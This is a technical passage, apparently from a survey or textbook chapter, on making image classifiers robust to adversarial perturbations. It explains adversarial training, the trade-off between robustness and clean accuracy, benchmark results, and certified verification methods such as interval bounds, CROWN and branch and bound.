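Denoising blocks and MeanSparse both relied on adversarial training for most of their accuracy under attack. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The finished network has no extra parts, so it runs as fast as others of its size. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls adversarial training the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

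### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the worst-case loss, which any defence has to keep small, and the outer part is the search for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of that loss.

Training alternates between the two parts on small batches of images. The developer first holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD on each image $x_i$ to get an adversarial version $x_i'$. He then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but with the attacked images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as

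$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i', y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The linear cat classifier shows what this does to the weights. The inner search moves each pixel by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, as before, and the cat's loss rises from 0.34 to 0.73. If $p$ is the probability the classifier now gives to "cat" (48%), the update changes each weight by

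$$\Delta w_i = \eta(1-p)\,x_i \;-\; \eta(1-p)\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

The first term also occurs in ordinary training, though with a different $p$. The second comes from the attack and pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, regardless of the weight's size. Truck pictures exert the same kind of pull. A weight therefore stays away from zero only if its pixel is useful enough, over many images, to outweigh the pull. Adversarial training thus penalises adding up thousands of weak clues, which made the classifier easy to attack.

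### Why the inner search makes the method heuristic

For a linear classifier, the inner search finds the true worst case. If it did so for a deep network, a low enough loss on an image would prove that no allowed attack could change its label. But PGD only finds some point where the loss is high, and a worse one may exist:

$$L(\theta, x'_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x'} L(\theta, x', y).$$

A low training loss can mean either that the network has become robust or that the search for adversarial examples has become ineffective. Testers face the same ambiguity when a network shows high accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues presented their objective as specifying a security guarantee. An exact solution would provide that guarantee for the training images, but their algorithm does not, so surveys classify adversarial training as heuristic.

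The weight update is also an approximation. Danskin's theorem says that, for a smooth loss, the gradient computed at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because a deep network's loss usually isn't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on seeing the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

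Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attacker increased the number of steps from 40 to 100 and restarted the search 20 times. A stronger attack still reduces accuracy somewhat, so the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) slightly overstates the case when it describes a model trained this way as being as robust as the attack it was trained on.

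Later attacks have lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks only slightly, though. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below their original figure. Most of the defences in the previous sections lost far more when attacked properly.

### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Recent work on CIFAR-10 commonly uses ten PGD steps per image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training iteration then requires nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single FGSM step would avoid most of the extra computation.

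Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, FGSM training gave no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of adversarial examples that the network can overfit to them, and it then does badly on clean images too. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so FGSM training works reasonably well.

Later versions start the step from a random point within the budget. RobustBench lists one of them, from 2020, at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to Mądry and colleagues' result with a much smaller network. However, one-step training can fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network gets more robust for a while, and then its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM keeps rising.

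It can happen because FGSM checks only one point, usually at the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss on an image peaks when the attacker has moved 4/255 in the FGSM direction and is low again at the full step of 8/255. Training on the full step then doesn't penalise the peak, but PGD, which takes smaller steps, finds it easily.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

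| Training method | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with added noise | 22.68 | 14.57 | 10.30 | 0.00 |
| One step, with noise and a penalty to prevent collapse | 22.93 | 14.73 | 10.35 | 3.46 |
| PGD, ten steps | 23.78 | 15.61 | 10.93 | 4.13 |

At the three smaller budgets, one-step training is only about a point worse than PGD. At the largest budget, it fails completely without the penalty, although even PGD's 4.13% would have little practical use.

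Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, describe another remedy, which is to start each one-step search from the perturbation found for the same image on the previous pass through the data. Over many passes, this makes the one-step search more like a multi-step one. They still list catastrophic overfitting among the main unsolved problems in the field.

### Examples from other networks, and changes to the loss

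Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the adversarial examples on other, trained networks. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients, because the attack doesn't use those gradients. The examples also resemble the ones a black-box attacker would transfer from a substitute network, and the method did well against such attacks on ImageNet. It protects much less against white-box attacks, and Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

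Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, changes the loss instead. It adds a penalty when the logits $z(x)$ for a clean image differ from those for its adversarial version:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method's designers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against white-box PGD at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated it the same year with a longer attack and measured 0.6%. A penalty on the difference between two outputs helps only if $x'$ is close to the worst case. Otherwise, the network can satisfy it by making the search harder. This is also the 27.9% that Xie and colleagues took as the best earlier result when they introduced their denoising blocks, so their baseline was far too generous.

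TRADES, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), also compares two outputs, but it has held up. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right and an attacker can change the answer:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

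Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The inner search directly maximises the difference that training then reduces, which is not the case in logit pairing. When the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 71% to 48%, the divergence is about 0.106. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total loss is $0.34 + 5 \times 0.106$, about 0.87. A developer who cares more about clean accuracy can lower $\beta$. The second term needs no label, so the developer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

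RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08% under AutoAttack and 84.92% on clean images. That is nine points higher under attack and two points lower on clean images than the entry for Mądry and colleagues, which uses the same network design. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new loss. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images starts to fall if adversarial training runs too long, and argued that stopping early could match the gains of nearly all the recent variants. Their PGD-trained network scored 53.42%, though it was wider than the TRADES network.

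### What raised robust accuracy after 2020

The RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much data and network size contributed. A WideResNet is a common image classifier, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives accuracy under the best known attack.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
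| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional real images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | PreActResNet-18 (small) | 100 million generated | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

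The first two rows use the same architecture, and the extra images add 8.7 points of robust accuracy. The three rows for 2021 use the same amount of data, and the largest network beats the smallest by 7.6 points. But the small network with generated images is more robust than the large one without them.

Better generated images also help. The 2023 network used half as many as its 2021 counterpart, but they came from a better diffusion model, and it scored 4.6 points higher. It is a little surprising that generated images help at all, since the generators usually learn from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The generated images may help by filling the gaps between real examples, so that the network trains on more of the region an attacker can reach.

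### The scaling study and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, with 0 as a perfect match. In one of their models, the loss under attack depends on the number of weights $N$ and the number of images $D$:

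$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$. ($\beta$ is here just an exponent, unrelated to the one in TRADES.)

Minimising this loss for a fixed amount of computing gives the best balance between network size and dataset size. With good images, ten times the computing should go into a network about 3 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with 79 million weights, instead of 267 million, with the same amount of computing. It reached 71.59%, almost a point above the record, and needs less than a third of the computing to run. A larger training run then gave the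 73.71% in the table. These results are good evidence for the formula within the range tested.

Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. They also estimate that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times what their best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The estimate is so far outside the measured range that it could easily be wrong by a large factor, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training algorithm or architecture.

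To check whether the ceiling was real, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. If people are right on all the other images, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 images "invalid" because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else, so no classifier should be expected to give the original label. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

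The two figures near 90% agree less closely than they seem to. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, which would put the ceiling at about 93%, and people also made mistakes on some of the unaltered pictures. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool one network. An attack aimed at people might lower the ceiling by making more images look like something else within the same budget. The study used only three human judges, all from the research team. It gives good reason to believe that the ceiling at 8/255 is below 100%, but not a precise estimate of it.

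### The best current results

On 2 April 2026, the 73.71% result from 2024 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255. In May 2026, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, gave these as the highest robust accuracies for the other standard settings:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
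| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so at equal budgets the gap between the two datasets would be larger than the one between 73.71% and 59.68%. The tables also miss some work, including *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reported about 71% on ImageNet at the same ImageNet budget after training a very large network on a web dataset of about a billion images.

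### Attacks the training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks within one norm and one perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. They also reported that the network kept good accuracy under $L_2$ attacks up to 4.5, but conceded that such perturbations could confuse a person. If a network appears to resist changes that large, the attack may have been too weak.

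Training against attacks in one norm may not protect a network against attacks in another, because the two budgets allow different changes. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the standard $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the $L_\infty$ limit allows, far exceeds that $L_2$ budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench's $L_\infty$ list with attacks in several norms and concludes that this exposes failures that do not show up in a single-norm score. However, some of its budgets are extreme. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times what these networks were trained for, so a failure there would not count against the original robustness claim.

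Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle ordinary image corruption. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The network with standard training classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They also report that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. Anyone concerned about fog as well as attacks would therefore have to test for it separately.

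### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. Among exact architecture matches, the average loss of clean accuracy was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with $L_2$ budgets, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These averages include many old networks, so they overstate the loss from the best current methods. The largest gap he reports, 54.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier, is for a small network from a paper on certified training.

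Bunzel credits Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues with showing that the trade-off is inherent. Their argument, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), uses a simple artificial dataset. Each picture has one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time and which the attacker cannot change enough to matter. It also has many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. A classifier that adds up the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, but a small $L_\infty$ perturbation can shift all of them towards the other class.

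An attacked cat then looks just like one of the rare trucks whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that gets those trucks right must get the attacked cats wrong. If the strong feature is reliable with probability $p$ and the clean error is $\delta$, the robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four points. More training data does not change this, because the limit applies to every classifier.

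The proof is sound, but it shows only that some datasets have this property. Whether photographs have it is an empirical question. Zhao and colleagues name insufficient training data as one influence on the trade-off, and the RobustBench figures support them. For the WideResNet-70-16, more and better data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 70.69% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 93.25%. Both numbers could not have risen together if the 2020 networks had already been at an inherent limit.

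A gap in accuracy on clean images remains. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 using 20 million generated images reaches 92.44%, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's ordinarily trained version and the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for the same design. Neither reference network was trained on the same generated images, which might have raised its accuracy. The evidence suggests that limited data caused much of the early loss, but it doesn't settle whether the last few points are inherent to adversarial training. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one architecture on the same images with and without attacks, and see whether the gap keeps shrinking as the number of images grows. The gap is still much larger on harder datasets.

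Developers can also recover clean accuracy by running two networks. MixedNUTS (2024) combines a robust classifier with a standard one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Running both takes more computation per image, but robust accuracy is only a few points below that of the leading model.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures or describes them. Many rely on an image encoder like CLIP, a network that learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. An attacker who perturbs the picture can change those numbers and therefore what the model writes. Bartoldson and colleagues saw the failure to solve robustness on even a simple dataset like CIFAR-10 as a sign that making such large general models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

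*Double Visual Defense* (2025), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, describes adversarial training in two stages. The first trains the image encoder on attacked images from the start, using web-scale data, whereas earlier work had mostly fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on attacked images for a short time. The second attacks the images again while the full model learns to follow instructions about them. The paper reports robustness about 20% above the previous best models on ImageNet and about 30% above earlier work on image captioning. Like all figures for adversarial training, these depend on the attacks used to measure them. They cover only perturbed images, so attacks through the text of a question are outside the threat model.

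## How can robustness be proved from a network's weights?

After adversarial training, there may still be an attack that PGD missed. A deterministic verifier can rule this out for a given image by using the network's weights to calculate how far any allowed change to the image could move the output.

An attack succeeds if some other class $y'$ gets at least as large a logit as the true class $y$. Verification therefore amounts to finding the smallest margin between the two within the budget:

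$$\mathcal{M}(y,y') = \min_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\big[f(x')_y - f(x')_{y'}\big].$$

If this number is positive for every other class, the image is robust. A proof therefore needs a positive lower bound on it. For the linear cat classifier, the exact value was the score minus $30.72\,\epsilon$, but deep networks have no such formula.

### Why exact answers take so long

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Li and colleagues call a neuron stable if its input is always positive or always negative for every perturbation within the budget. A stable neuron acts as a linear function over that range, so it causes no difficulty. The input to an unstable neuron may be positive or negative, depending on what the attacker does.

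Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and its smallest margin is easy to find. But 20 unstable neurons have about a million on-off combinations, and 60 have about $10^{18}$. Some methods skip most of these combinations, but none is known to do so for every network. The problem is NP-complete because researchers can write logic puzzles as ReLU networks, so a verifier that was always exact and fast would also solve those puzzles quickly. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can even promise to certify, say, a tenth of the true robust radius for every network.

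Practical verifiers therefore often use a relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the attacker can reach with a larger, simpler set. The smallest margin over this larger set is a lower bound on the true minimum margin. Tighter bounds, which are closer to the true minimum, usually take more computation.

### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, its weighted sums $Wx+b$ lie between

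$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. The ReLU function then raises any negative end of an interval to zero. This takes four matrix multiplications per layer instead of the usual one, so it is nearly as fast as running the network.

Take a network with a single input $x$, equal to 1.0, and a budget of 0.2, so that $x$ can be anything in $[0.8, 1.2]$. Two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the margin is

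$$m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3.$$

The two units cancel, so the true margin is 0.3 whatever the attacker does. IBP gives each unit the interval $[0.8, 1.2]$ and combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$ to get $0.8 - 1.2 + 0.3 = -0.1$. It therefore returns "not verified", although no attack exists. With a budget of 0.1, $x$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and the bound is $0.9 - 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.1$, which is positive, so IBP certifies the input.

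The bound of $-0.1$ would require $x$ to be 0.8 for one unit and 1.2 for the other. IBP allows this because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared input. In a deep network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

### Tracking the shared input

A linear relaxation preserves how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, $x$ is always positive, so both units equal $x$ exactly and the margin is $x - x + 0.3 = 0.3$, which removes the gap at either budget.

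Unstable neurons require an approximation. Suppose $x$ can lie anywhere in $[-0.2, 0.6]$. The graph of ReLU now has a bend at zero. The straight line joining its two ends, $0.75x + 0.15$, lies above it, and any line $ax$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 lies below it. Using the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; ax - (0.75x + 0.15) + 0.3 \;=\; (a-0.75)\,x + 0.15.$$

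With $a=0$, the worst case is $-0.3$, no better than IBP. With $a=1$ it is 0.10, and with $a=0.75$ it is 0.15, the best result this method can give. CROWN, a widely used verifier of this type, sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

The bound is still below 0.3 because the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At $x=0$, it allows $h_1$ to be 0 while $h_2$ is 0.15. No method that bounds each neuron separately with straight lines can beat a linear program that uses all the lines at once, a limit Li and colleagues call a "convex barrier". In the example, the linear program also gives 0.15. Solving such a program for a typical CIFAR-10 network takes hours to days per image, and the certified radius is still usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one a complete verifier finds. Multi-neuron relaxations overcome the barrier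 by bounding a few neurons together, but the tightest version may need exponentially many constraints.

### Dual and semidefinite bounds

Wong and Kolter (2018) avoid solving the linear program by using its dual, the maximisation problem that accompanies every linear minimisation. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, so the verifier can use a reasonable guess instead of finding the best solution. Wong and Kolter compute their guess in one backward pass through the network, much like computing a gradient. In the example, choosing the slope $a$ amounts to choosing a dual solution. Their rule copies the slope of the upper line, 0.75, which happens to be the best choice here. The bound is also differentiable, so a developer can train a network to improve it.

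Raghunathan and colleagues took a different approach, semidefinite relaxation. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU neuron with input $z$ and output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

The last condition contains products, which linear programs cannot handle, so the method collects the number 1 and all the activations in a list $v$ and treats the table of their products, $P = vv^{\top}$, as the unknown. Requiring $P$ to have exactly this form would leave the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, a weaker property that every such table has. Because $P$ contains products of different neurons' activations, it preserves some of the relationships between neurons that are lost when each neuron is bounded separately. The early two-layer defence that guaranteed at most 35% error on MNIST used a bound from this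 family.

The drawback is the size of $P$, which has about 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 neurons. According to Li and colleagues, verifying a network with about a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day even with a specialised solver, and they recommend other methods for now. Researchers are still looking for relaxations of this general kind that need less computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses convolutional networks with roughly 0.17 to 1.05 million weights, which is small for an image classifier.

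### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns a fast relaxation into a complete verifier. It computes a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. It also stops if it finds an allowed input with a negative margin. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and the verifier repeats these steps on any case that remains undecided.

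Suppose the constant in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.3, with $x$ still in $[-0.2, 0.6]$. The best linear lower bound on the margin is then $-0.05$, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. Splitting the problem by whether the first unit is on or off does prove it. If the unit is on, $x$ is at least zero, so both units equal $x$ and the margin is 0.1. If it is off, both units are zero and the margin is again 0.1. This example needs only one split, but networks with thousands of unstable neurons may need far more than any computer can process.

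The leading program of this type is α,β-CROWN. The α part tunes the slopes, and the β part builds the on-off conditions into the same calculation. A graphics processor can then bound many cases quickly without calling a linear-programming solver for each one. The program also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation.

α,β-CROWN finished first of 13 tools in the 2026 round of an annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool gained 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. The organisers rescaled the scores so that every set of problems counted equally, and capped the total time for each set at six hours. The result shows that α,β-CROWN is a strong general-purpose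 tool under these limits, but not how large a network it can handle.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained seven-layer networks with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255, it verified none of the first ten images. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could handle a quarter of all images would fail on all ten about one time in 18. But the result fits the earlier evidence that proofs for larger adversarially trained networks are rarely feasible.

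### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A designer can also build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. If the smallest margin at an image is $m$ and no margin has a Lipschitz constant above $L$, then no change smaller than

$$\frac{m}{L}$$

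can alter the label. The verifier only has to run the network and divide. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) put it in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the certificate costs a single forward pass.

A useful $L$ is hard to find. A simple bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the bound is 1,024, even if no actual change is doubled by every layer. The resulting certificates are nearly useless for ordinary networks.

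Designers therefore constrain the layers in advance. According to *LiST* (2026), certified defences have traditionally fixed $L$ at 1, either by rescaling each layer's weights (spectral normalisation) or by using weights that preserve lengths (orthogonalisation). If the logit vector has an $L_2$ Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two logits has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$. An $L_2$ change smaller than about 0.35 then cannot alter the predicted class of a picture with a margin of 0.5.

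*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks to between 1 and 2 billion weights on ImageNet and improves certified accuracy over earlier ones by up to 8% at a perturbation budget of 1. In Li and colleagues' leaderboard of August 2022, only methods based on random noise certified any robustness on ImageNet, so that part of their survey is out of date.

$L_2$ certificates convert poorly to $L_\infty$ budgets, so Zhang and colleagues designed a network for $L_\infty$ directly. They replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

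$$h = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

If every input changes by at most $\epsilon$, the largest difference between $x$ and $w$ also changes by at most $\epsilon$, whereas the linear cat classifier multiplied the budget by 30.72. SortNet, a later network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the results below.

### Tightness against scale

Li and colleagues rank verification methods for general networks by tightness and record the largest dataset on which each had worked by August 2022, at a budget of at least 1/255. The table lists the methods from loosest to tightest, and $w$ is the number of neurons per layer. Tiny ImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

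| Method | Largest dataset | How computation grows with $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound for an ordinary network | Tiny ImageNet | $w^2$ |
| Intervals | Tiny ImageNet | $w^2$ |
| Zonotopes (boxes with slanted sides) | Tiny ImageNet | $w^3$ |
| Linear bounds such as CROWN, and dual bounds | Tiny ImageNet | $w^3$ |
| Full linear program | CIFAR-10 | Polynomial |
| Semidefinite relaxation | CIFAR-10 | Polynomial |
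| Multi-neuron relaxation | CIFAR-10 | From $w^3$ to exponential |
| Branch and bound (exact) | CIFAR-10 | Exponential |

No method in the table is both tight and able to scale beyond CIFAR-10, but the ranking depends on the network. Interval methods reached Tiny ImageNet only because developers trained networks to suit them, and on such networks they certify nearly as much as the best linear relaxations. On ordinary networks with more than about ten layers, even the tighter linear methods certify nothing useful.

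### Training on the bounds

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the loss. The developer computes the lowest possible margins with IBP, treats them as if they were the network's real output, and takes the cross-entropy. The true worst-case loss then lies between two numbers that a computer can calculate:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \;\le\; \max_{x'} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side and interval training lowers the right-hand side. In the first example, the true margin of 0.3 corresponds to a loss of 0.55, and the interval bound of $-0.1$ to a loss of 0.74. If the two hidden units enter the margin with weights $c$ and $-c$ instead of 1 and $-1$, the interval bound becomes $0.3 - 0.4c$, so interval training shrinks $c$ until the bound is nearly exact. This makes the network easy to verify, but the training also penalises subtracting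 one feature from another, which is how the network detects edges, among other things. A network trained this way is therefore less accurate on clean images.

The original version, by Gowal and colleagues, raised the budget gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule with better starting weights and extra regularisation. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output.

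Newer methods aim for something between the two sides of the inequality. SABR first finds an adversarial example with PGD and then computes interval bounds over a small box around it, inside the full budget. In the example, a box a quarter of the full width gives a lower bound of 0.2 instead of $-0.1$. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

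Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The proof comes after training, when a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks each test image over the full perturbation budget.

Two recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the new network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and adds the IBP loss. Melis and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. Lowering $\alpha$ improved clean accuracy. It also improved certified accuracy until the verifier suddenly began to fail on many more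 images.

### Why can looser bounds train better?

De Palma notes that the loosest relaxations have outperformed the rest in training, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, and attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the loosest relaxations.

A tight bound can be discontinuous. CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lower line, for example, sets the slope to 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. The lower bound on the neuron's output is then 0 for a range of $[-0.41, 0.40]$ but $-0.39$ for $[-0.39, 0.40]$, whereas the interval bound is 0 for both. With CROWN's rule, a tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient does not account for the jump.

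Melis and colleagues cite two studies that support different parts of the explanation. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training makes the interval bounds tighter, while training on other relaxations does not. Interval bounds that are loose on an ordinary network may therefore be fairly tight on a network trained with them.

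Newer results suggest that the benefit of looser bounds depends on the perturbation budget. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods with an automated search. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP by about five points of certified accuracy and did best when it kept some weight on the tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, it did best when it ended training almost entirely on interval bounds. Some of the earlier evidence against tighter bounds may reflect poor tuning.

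### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues' search, and the rest from Melis and colleagues' comparison. Each row uses a separate network for each budget. All except SortNet are ReLU networks.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
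|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR | 80.15 | 64.44 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

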